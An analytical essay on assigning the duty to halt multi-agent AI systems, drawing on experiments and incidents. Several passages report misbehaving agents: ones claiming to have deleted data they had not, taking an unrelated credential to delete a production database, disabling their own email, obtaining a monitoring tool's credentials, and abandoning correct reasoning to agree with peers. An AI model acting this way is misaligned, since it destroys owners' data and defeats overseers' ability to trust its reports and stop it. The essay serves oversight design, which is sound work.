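The safety lead had nearly everything that a night engineer needs to halt a system. It could test the finished program and edit the files, it had authority over the other coders' work, and it had instructions to make the whole program safe. The other coders could also edit files, and in one version they were also given the duty to make the program safe, but each shared it with seven others. Giving the duty to one lead resembles the solution to the volunteer's dilemma in which everyone knows who will act. Srinivasan and colleagues note that Naumov and Tao's theorem also favours giving one agent authority over the outcome, although the experiment instead measures whether agents that would act when alone also act in a team.

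Repairing a program is easier to accept than halting one, because the safety lead could meet its duty and still deliver finished work, while an agent that halts the retailer's ordering leaves the job undone. Srinivasan and colleagues also point out that keeping to an assigned task is often sensible, since agents that take the initiative can do damage too. The retailer would not want any of its forty copies to shut down the warehouse system over a misunderstanding. Because all the models came from one company, the results may not hold for a team that mixes models from several.

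### Agents that go along with the others

An agent might notice that something is wrong and still not say so if the other agents seem satisfied. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) tested this in 22,500 trials. In each trial, a model received a problem and a wrong answer that up to five other AI models supposedly supported. The other models were simulated, so the model could not discuss the problem with them.

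GPT-5.4 solved every problem in one set when it worked alone, but only 43 per cent when two simulated colleagues backed the wrong answer. On a set of programming problems, its accuracy fell from 100 to 23 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did worse, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave way, however many colleagues there were. In some trials, a model worked out the right answer in its written reasoning and then gave the wrong one. Changing the order in which the colleagues appeared could raise accuracy from 37 to 61 per cent, and colleagues from the model's own family had a stronger effect than a mixed group.

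Conformity seems a better name for this than Shehata and Li's term, "bystander effect", because the models adopted an answer that others had endorsed. Bystanders in the classic studies fail to help because others could help instead. Conformity could still prevent a halt. If one of the retailer's copies calculates that the warehouse is full while the others report a normal night, it may report a normal night too. In the OpenAI incident, one agent gave its peers' conduct as a reason to continue. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest that developers can avoid the problem, and that a company choosing a model to monitor others should test for it.

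Asking agents about their responsibilities would be a poor test of how they will act. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) studied pairs of agents making risky decisions and found that what they said about responsibility had little relation to how far they compromised. An agent that accepts responsibility for stopping a bad run when asked may therefore do nothing when one occurs.

A closer copy of the classic bystander experiment was still being planned in September 2026. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports 41,904 trials of seven well-known psychological experiments on language models, and lists a bystander test with several agents on a shared channel among its planned experiments. In the completed trials, adding one sentence about the model's persona could remove or reverse some of the effects. Any result about passive agents may depend just as heavily on how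 their instructions are worded.

In experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues and by Shehata and Li, some agents left a problem to others or hid a correct conclusion. Either behavior would make an agent unreliable at raising an alarm. But neither group asked an agent to halt a running system, shut down another agent, or pass on an order to stop, so the experiments cannot show how often an agent with a working stop control would use it or whether the other agents would comply.

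### What a stop order has to reach

In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, no agent needed to stop the team, because the researchers' software ended the run when every agent's queue of tasks and messages was empty or a time limit expired. An idle agent started again whenever something new arrived in its queue. Outside a laboratory, someone has to set the time limit, and a system that runs overnight may not have one.

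*Agents of Chaos* tested a less controlled system, with messier results. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead six agents that had their own email accounts, chat channels and virtual machines. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, so newer models might do better. In one dispute over keeping information confidential, an agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email program without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone.

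It is hard to say who was responsible for the agent disabling its own email. Someone had pressed it for confidentiality, its owner had given it free access to the machine, and whoever set it up had left out the tool it needed. Each contributed, but probably none of them wanted that result. The owner was still the obvious person to stop the agent, since the study defines an owner as someone who controls the agent's deployment and can withdraw its permissions. But the agents also obeyed people who were not their owners, and some attackers impersonated an owner. An agent that cannot tell who its owner is might ignore a genuine order to stop or obey a false one.

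These agents could also start work without a new request. By default, the software woke each agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needed attention, and scheduled jobs could run in sessions separate from the main conversation. An owner who typed "stop" into the chat might not have reached a job in another session, and the agent would wake again within half an hour unless somebody changed the schedule. In practice, the agents were easier to control than this design implies, but only because the scheduling often failed and people started most of the agents' actions themselves.

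Agents sometimes reported finishing tasks they had not finished, such as saying they had deleted confidential data that was still accessible. An agent could also be wrong about having stopped its background jobs, so the engineer would have to check the list of running jobs directly.

It is harder to establish how many commercial systems give an engineer such a list, or a control that reaches everything on it. Hu and colleagues' ratings of ten multi-agent applications give a rough indication. The four applications in robotics, gaming, financial trading and recommendation had no provision for oversight. Five others had only limited oversight, which in industrial automation came from another AI system. The ratings do not cover whether anyone could stop the applications. A trading system with no oversight might still have an off switch, but nobody would have the job of watching for when it was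 needed.

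## Ways to assign the duty to stop

If nobody has the job of deciding when to use a system's off switch, the obvious remedy is to give somebody that job. A company can appoint overseers who make sure in advance that a halt is possible, or make one person responsible for the whole system. It can also have the system stop unless someone approves it to continue. Where several companies are involved, contracts can pass duties from one to the next. A halt requires knowledge, authority, means and duty, and these designs provide them to different degrees and fail in different ways.

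### Overseers who answer for the structure

Many disasters stem from how an organisation is set up. But Thompson points out that looking for whoever set it up that way soon leads back to the problem of many hands, because the structure is usually the work of many people over many years, some of whom have left. He calls his solution prospective design responsibility. Investigators first separate the individual mistakes in a past failure from the defects in the structure. The organisation then names overseers who must monitor the structure and change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this and another disaster follows, everyone knows whom to blame, even if many other people contributed.

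At the retailer, an overseer of this kind would find out, months before an emergency, whether anyone could stop the orders. The overseer would read the contracts, notice that the tool company can freeze the account but has no reason to, and order a drill in which an engineer halts the live system and checks that nothing restarts. The overseer would have no direct role during the emergency, but would have a duty to make sure beforehand that somebody else has everything needed to halt the system.

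Thompson wants overseers to be independent, so that they cannot easily claim they had no choice, and knowledgeable, so that they cannot claim they did not know. But people learn most about an organisation by working in it and making friends there, which can make them less independent. Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, one federal agency both promoted and regulated offshore drilling, and its top officials enjoyed perks from the industry and could expect jobs there later. The government has since split the agency into three, but Thompson still expects the most competent regulators to come from the same background as the people they regulate. He would therefore add a second body with a different outlook, such as a citizens' advisory council.

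OpenAI has a similar pair of bodies. Its Safety Advisory Group consists of its own safety leaders, who know the systems, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board is supposed to provide independent oversight. OpenAI describes both as part of its established arrangements, so both presumably existed in June 2026, when its on-call staff advised against stopping the test. Overseers can prevent such a decision only if they have already asked who may stop a test at night and on what grounds.

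Thompson admits the irony of tackling the problem of many hands by adding more of them. He answers that the new overseers have precise responsibilities and no other work. That is a fair answer about blame, but extra overseers could still slow a halt if engineers started waiting for their approval. Each new layer of oversight also seems to need another above it. Thompson prefers bodies on the same level with different tasks, and where a higher body is unavoidable, he would keep its job narrow.

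His example is the credit-rating agencies, which gave high ratings to risky securities before the financial crisis that began in 2007. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their products, so an agency that gave poor ratings could lose clients. The US Senate adopted a plan for an independent board that would assign an agency to each new security but not review the ratings. Congress dropped the plan from the final law. A firm that tests shutdown controls has the same conflict of interest if it is chosen and paid by the company it tests, and a board that assigned testers might help there too.

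### One owner for the whole system

The simplest arrangement is to name one person with authority over every part of the system. The case for this is strong because everyone knows who will act, so nobody waits for someone else to volunteer. Teams don't have to negotiate with each other, and the alert goes to one phone. In the sepsis experiment, one safety lead did better than eight coders who shared the same duty. Of the four designs, only this one can give a single person all four elements, provided the company supplies a live view of the system and working controls.

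According to SmarterArticles, Elizabeth Renieris and three co-authors, who wrote up the expert panel run by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, recommend that companies "Name a human accountable for every decision". They reason that courts, regulators and boards need someone to hold responsible. They also recommend governing the whole system, including the developers who built it and the company that deploys it. SmarterArticles sees a tension between these recommendations, because naming one person is much easier than organising everyone else.

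Most of the panel opposed treating agents as autonomous decision makers, but someone can agree with them without wanting one person to answer for everything.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a technical way to link an agent to its owner. In its example, Alice, the registered owner of a trading agent, issues it a digital credential that lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times. Another company that deals with the agent can then find out that Alice is answerable for it. But the credential does not show Alice what the agent is doing, and it does not stop the trades before it expires.

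### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can end up protecting the system by absorbing the blame. She mentions the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver at the wheel, whose job was to take over in an emergency, faced possible manslaughter charges when Elish wrote.

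Her main historical case is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off water to the steam generators. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

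Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Yet the plant's managers had known about problems with the pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running, and the designers had left out the gauge. Elish objects that the operators were blamed because they were closest to the accident, though she does not deny that they made it worse.

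The operators at Three Mile Island had the authority and the means to stop machinery, but they stopped the wrong machinery. A named owner who can stop a system but sees misleading information about it is therefore a danger to other people as well as a convenient person to blame. If the retailer's engineer relied on the overnight summary, they might well halt a component that was limiting the damage.

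The 16 interviews that SmarterArticles summarises show how ordinary workers end up in this position. For *From Tool to Agent* (2026), Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed six people in healthcare, five in finance and five in management, for about an hour and a half each. The doctors used AI as an assistant and kept the final decision, but a banker said of the software's loan decisions that "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Two other bankers said the software gave them little opportunity to consider that a customer's bankruptcy had followed a medical problem or natural disaster. Lee and colleagues call this mismatch between answering for a decision and having power over it an "accountability-authority asymmetry".

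The interviews with the management group are more relevant to halting. The software assigned shifts or recommended whom to hire, and workers could follow it without explanation but had to justify doing anything else. A recruiting director said, "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team." An owner who halts a run likewise has to defend that decision, but doesn't have to defend letting the run continue. The study was not about shutdowns, but the same incentive would lead the retailer's night engineer to put off halting a run.

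Experiments suggest that observers, and even operators, do little to correct the imbalance. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) reports that when a person and an AI share moral responsibility, people shift it towards the person, sometimes even when they are that person. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), an AI system limited human overseers to six, four, two or one possible interventions. The overseers held the system's developer no more responsible when they had one option than when they had six.

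To avoid creating a crumple zone, a company needs to give the owner authority as well as a job title. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States created a director of national intelligence with personal responsibility for coordination, but Thompson notes that the director never received the power over budgets and staff that the job needed. A good test of an owner's authority is whether the owner can refuse to let the system start until the alerts and controls work. Limiting what the owner answers for also helps. The retailer's engineer should answer for leaving the orders running after an alert, but not for the supplier's confirmation times or another engineer's restart rule.

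### Stopping unless someone objects

An owner with full power to stop a system may be asleep when it needs to be stopped. Under a default halt, work stops unless someone decides in time that it may continue. OpenAI moved towards such a rule after the Hugging Face attack, and its main changes had reached different stages when it published its technical report in August 2026.

| Change at OpenAI | Status in August 2026 |
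|---|---|
| The most severe alerts page staff day and night, and those staff can end the experiment | In place |
| Staff pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Expected of staff |
| Tests end automatically if nobody answers the alert | In development |
| Responders can halt tests across the company by type of workload, agent or task | In development |
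| A protocol sets out who decides on pausing, ending, isolating and restarting | Planned |

The alerts come from monitors that examine the models' written reasoning and their actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, so if it meets its targets, about an hour could pass between detection and a pause.

The rule about false alerts would probably have changed what happened on 27 June. To let the test continue, the on-call staff would have had to establish that the alert was false. It was true, because agents were scanning the network. A responder could still argue that a true alert about harmless behaviour counts as false, so OpenAI should rule out that reading in writing.

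The 30-minute rule might have helped less on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03, so a pause would have been due by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets, but the responders did not yet know which test to pause. The rule also may not have applied, because the alert came from a cybersecurity tool and OpenAI describes the rule in connection with its reasoning monitors. The planned tool for halting tests by type should help more, because responders could stop every hacking test first and investigate afterwards. No timer would have made a difference on 7 July, when the tests were already paused and somebody approved their return. The relevant rules there are the planned ones on who may approve a restart.

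With a default halt, staff need to know less before stopping the system, because they no longer have to show that harm is under way. It also gives them the authority to stop it in advance. An automatic halt also provides the means to stop the system, so nobody has to act at the time, but somebody still has to answer for how the company set the alerts and the time limit.

The design also has weaknesses. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns of alarm fatigue, in which overseers receive so many requests that they start approving them by habit. A tired responder who dismisses every alert within a minute complies with the 30-minute rule but defeats its purpose. Agents may also be able to interfere with the alarm. On 19 July they obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's monitoring tool, so the timer and the switch need to run somewhere the agents cannot reach.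 Stopping can also be dangerous, as cutting the engines that held the Deepwater Horizon in place would have been. In such cases the system should default to a safe state that engineers have designed beforehand, such as taking on no new work.

### What a deputy and a second alert are worth

Suppose the retailer's owner and a deputy with the same powers are each unreachable 5 per cent of the time, independently of each other. The chance that neither can be reached is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, so adding the deputy reduces unanswered alerts from one in twenty to one in four hundred.

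However, both of them depend on the same alert. If it fails to go off in 2 per cent of emergencies, the system keeps running in 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025 of them, or about 2.2 per cent. Shutting the system down automatically when an alert goes unanswered can reduce this only to 2 per cent, because the alert still has to go off first.

| Arrangement | Emergencies in which the system keeps running |
|---|---|
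| Owner, one alert | 6.9% |
| Owner and deputy, one alert | 2.2% |
| Owner and two deputies, one alert | 2.0% |
| Owner and deputy, one alert, automatic termination | 2.0% |
| Owner and deputy, two independent alerts | 0.3% |
| Owner and deputy, two independent alerts, automatic termination | 0.04% |

Once there is one deputy, adding a second alert helps far more than adding a second deputy. The second alert must use different data, or both alerts will miss the same emergencies. Provider A's abuse monitoring would be a good candidate because it covers the negotiations rather than the orders. The retailer can also treat silence from an alert program as an alarm. This would catch a program that had crashed, but not one that was running and had misclassified the orders.

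Automatic termination adds almost nothing in the one-alert rows because they assume that the owner and deputy are unreachable independently of each other. If a telephone outage cuts off both on 1 per cent of nights, and each is unreachable 5 per cent of the time overall, the system keeps running in about 3.1 per cent of emergencies. Automatic termination brings that back to 2 per cent. It also causes few needless halts. With one false alarm every night, the owner and deputy would both miss about one a year, which would halt the retailer's system once.

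The figures hold only if whoever answers makes the right decision and the halt works. The first condition seems optimistic given Three Mile Island and the events of 27 June.

### Passing duties along a chain

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that serves car rental firms. According to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it encountered a login that did not match. It looked for another credential, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume. Cursor supplied the agent, Anthropic supplied its model, and the hosting company Railway supplied the storage. Thirty hours later the founder of PocketOS was still working to restore service.

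The founder of PocketOS had deployed the agent himself, so it had an obvious owner. But once the agent had deleted the data, there was nothing left to halt. A narrower credential would have been more useful. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that an agent delegating part of a task should pass on only the access that part requires, with stricter limits on irreversible actions such as deleting a database.

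Suppose A delegates work to B, and B delegates some of it to C. A has no contract with C, so A can neither check C's work directly nor hold C liable. Tomašev and colleagues' larger proposal is therefore to make B answerable to A for everything B passes on. B monitors C and sends A a signed report on C's performance. If C causes a loss, A claims from B, and B claims from C. They concede that B may not want A to know who C is, which would leave A with little more than a signed summary.

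In a long chain, the person at the top cannot reasonably check what the fifth agent down is doing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything further down or halt and ask the human at the top for renewed authority. Since a model cannot pay, the liability would have to fall on the company that runs the agent. Only the second option stops the work. A company that chooses the first in effect insures the retailer, which may get its money back for the water, but the orders keep coming. A company with few assets could also accept far more liability than it could pay.

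In the same proposal, Tomašev and colleagues describe contracts that name a backup agent, which takes over automatically if the first one misses a deadline. This is useful after a crash, but it could also undo a deliberate halt, because a halted agent misses its deadline too. The contract would have to distinguish a halt from a crash, for example by cancelling the backup's permission along with the first agent's.

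Sending a stop order down a chain is unreliable. If each of four companies passes the order on 95 per cent of the time, it reaches the end only 81 per cent of the time. Expiring permissions avoid this problem because work stops unless they are renewed. Alice's credential lapses at its end time without anyone having to cancel it. Suppose permissions last 15 minutes and none can outlast the one it came from. If the company at the top refuses to renew, every agent below loses its access within 15 minutes. If permissions could outlast the ones they came from, each company could issue a fresh one just before its own ran out, and with four permissions in a row the last agent could carry on for nearly an hour. The drawback of expiring permissions is that an outage at the top also stops everyone below.

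*Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes other limits that a delegation can carry. It may be valid only under certain conditions, only for a fixed number of links, or only if several parties approve it. The last kind affects how many parties it takes to halt the work. If all five companies in a group must approve a permission, any one of them can end it by withdrawing. If three approvals are enough and all five have approved, three companies must withdraw before the permission lapses. A group that wants to be able to stop quickly should therefore require wide agreement to continue the work.

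Contracts along a chain can establish authority and duties between companies, which the other designs cannot do alone. Expiring permissions add some of the means to stop the system. Each company's knowledge remains patchy, because it sees mainly what the next one chooses to report.

### The retailer's system, rearranged

| Design | Knowledge | Authority | Means | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers | Of weaknesses, before an emergency | To change the structure or recommend changes | None on the night | To keep a halt possible |
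| Named owner | If the company provides it | Over the whole system | If the company provides them | To halt the system |
| Default halt | Needs less | Settled in advance | Automatic, if the alert goes off | Partly replaced by a rule |
| Duties along a chain | Through reports | Over the next company | Through expiring permissions | Between neighbouring companies |

The retailer needs parts of all four. It should begin by making the night engineer responsible for stopping the system, with a deputy who works in another city and uses another telephone network. Both should have a live feed of orders and standing permission to stop everything. The retailer should promise in writing not to punish anyone for ordering a halt in good faith, and should require a written reason from anyone who leaves a run going after an alert. The engineer then has to explain either choice, which removes much of the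 incentive to wait.

One alert goes off at the third identical order. A second comes from Provider A, whose contract now requires it to call the retailer's on-call line when its monitoring finds hundreds of similar negotiations. If nobody answers an alert within 15 minutes, the tool company's software freezes the account. The contract explicitly allows the tool company to do this and protects it from claims if the alarm was false. The timer runs on the tool company's own machines, so it still works when the retailer's console has stopped responding.

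On the night of the water orders, the first order went out at 3:00 and the third at 3:20. Even if the engineer and the deputy were both asleep, the account would have frozen at 3:35, after three surplus orders. The retailer would have had 600 cases of water too many instead of 6,000.

Provider B has a contractual duty to get runaway orders halted, but it sees only requests for short programs. The retailer should either send it the order data or take the duty back. Otherwise, Provider B's staff would become a "moral crumple zone", meaning they would take the blame for a failure they had little control over.

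An overseer has to keep all this working. The overseer should report to the board and not to the head of purchasing, whose targets favour keeping the system running. Every few months, the overseer has someone halt the live system without warning, then checks the list of running jobs, the restart settings and whether both telephones rang. After a real halt, the overseer also checks that nobody restarts the system until the owner can explain the alert, the step OpenAI seems to have missed on 7 July. Apart from the wages of two people on call, none of this is expensive for a company that can run forty copies of two models overnight.

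### Agents that no company put together

The arrangement works because the retailer assembled the system and the tool company can freeze all of it. Neither is true when the supplier's sales agent and a haulier's agent find each other through an open protocol. Each company can still name an owner for its agent, set a default halt and let the agent's permissions expire. But if the owner of the haulier's agent halts it, the supplier's agent may find another haulier within seconds. The number of parties who must act then grows with the number of hauliers willing to take the job.

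Expiring permissions also help less here, because they stop a whole chain only when every permission comes from the same source, and each of these agents acts on its own company's authority. Tomašev and colleagues discuss a central agent that can see every task and cancel any of them, but nobody has appointed one for the supplier and the hauliers. They also point out that such an agent would be a single point of failure. They expect agents that compete on speed and price to skip expensive safety checks unless rules forbid it.

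Something like the board in Thompson's credit-rating example may be the best available model. Whoever runs the protocol could admit only agents with a named owner, short-lived permissions and a tested stop line, and could expel an agent whose owner did not answer, all without watching the traffic. But an open protocol may have no operator with the power to refuse anyone, and expelling one haulier's agent would leave the others running. Halting all of them would delay medicines as well as bottled water. Someone would have to judge whether the combined harm justified a full halt, using reports from companies that each knew about only one agent.
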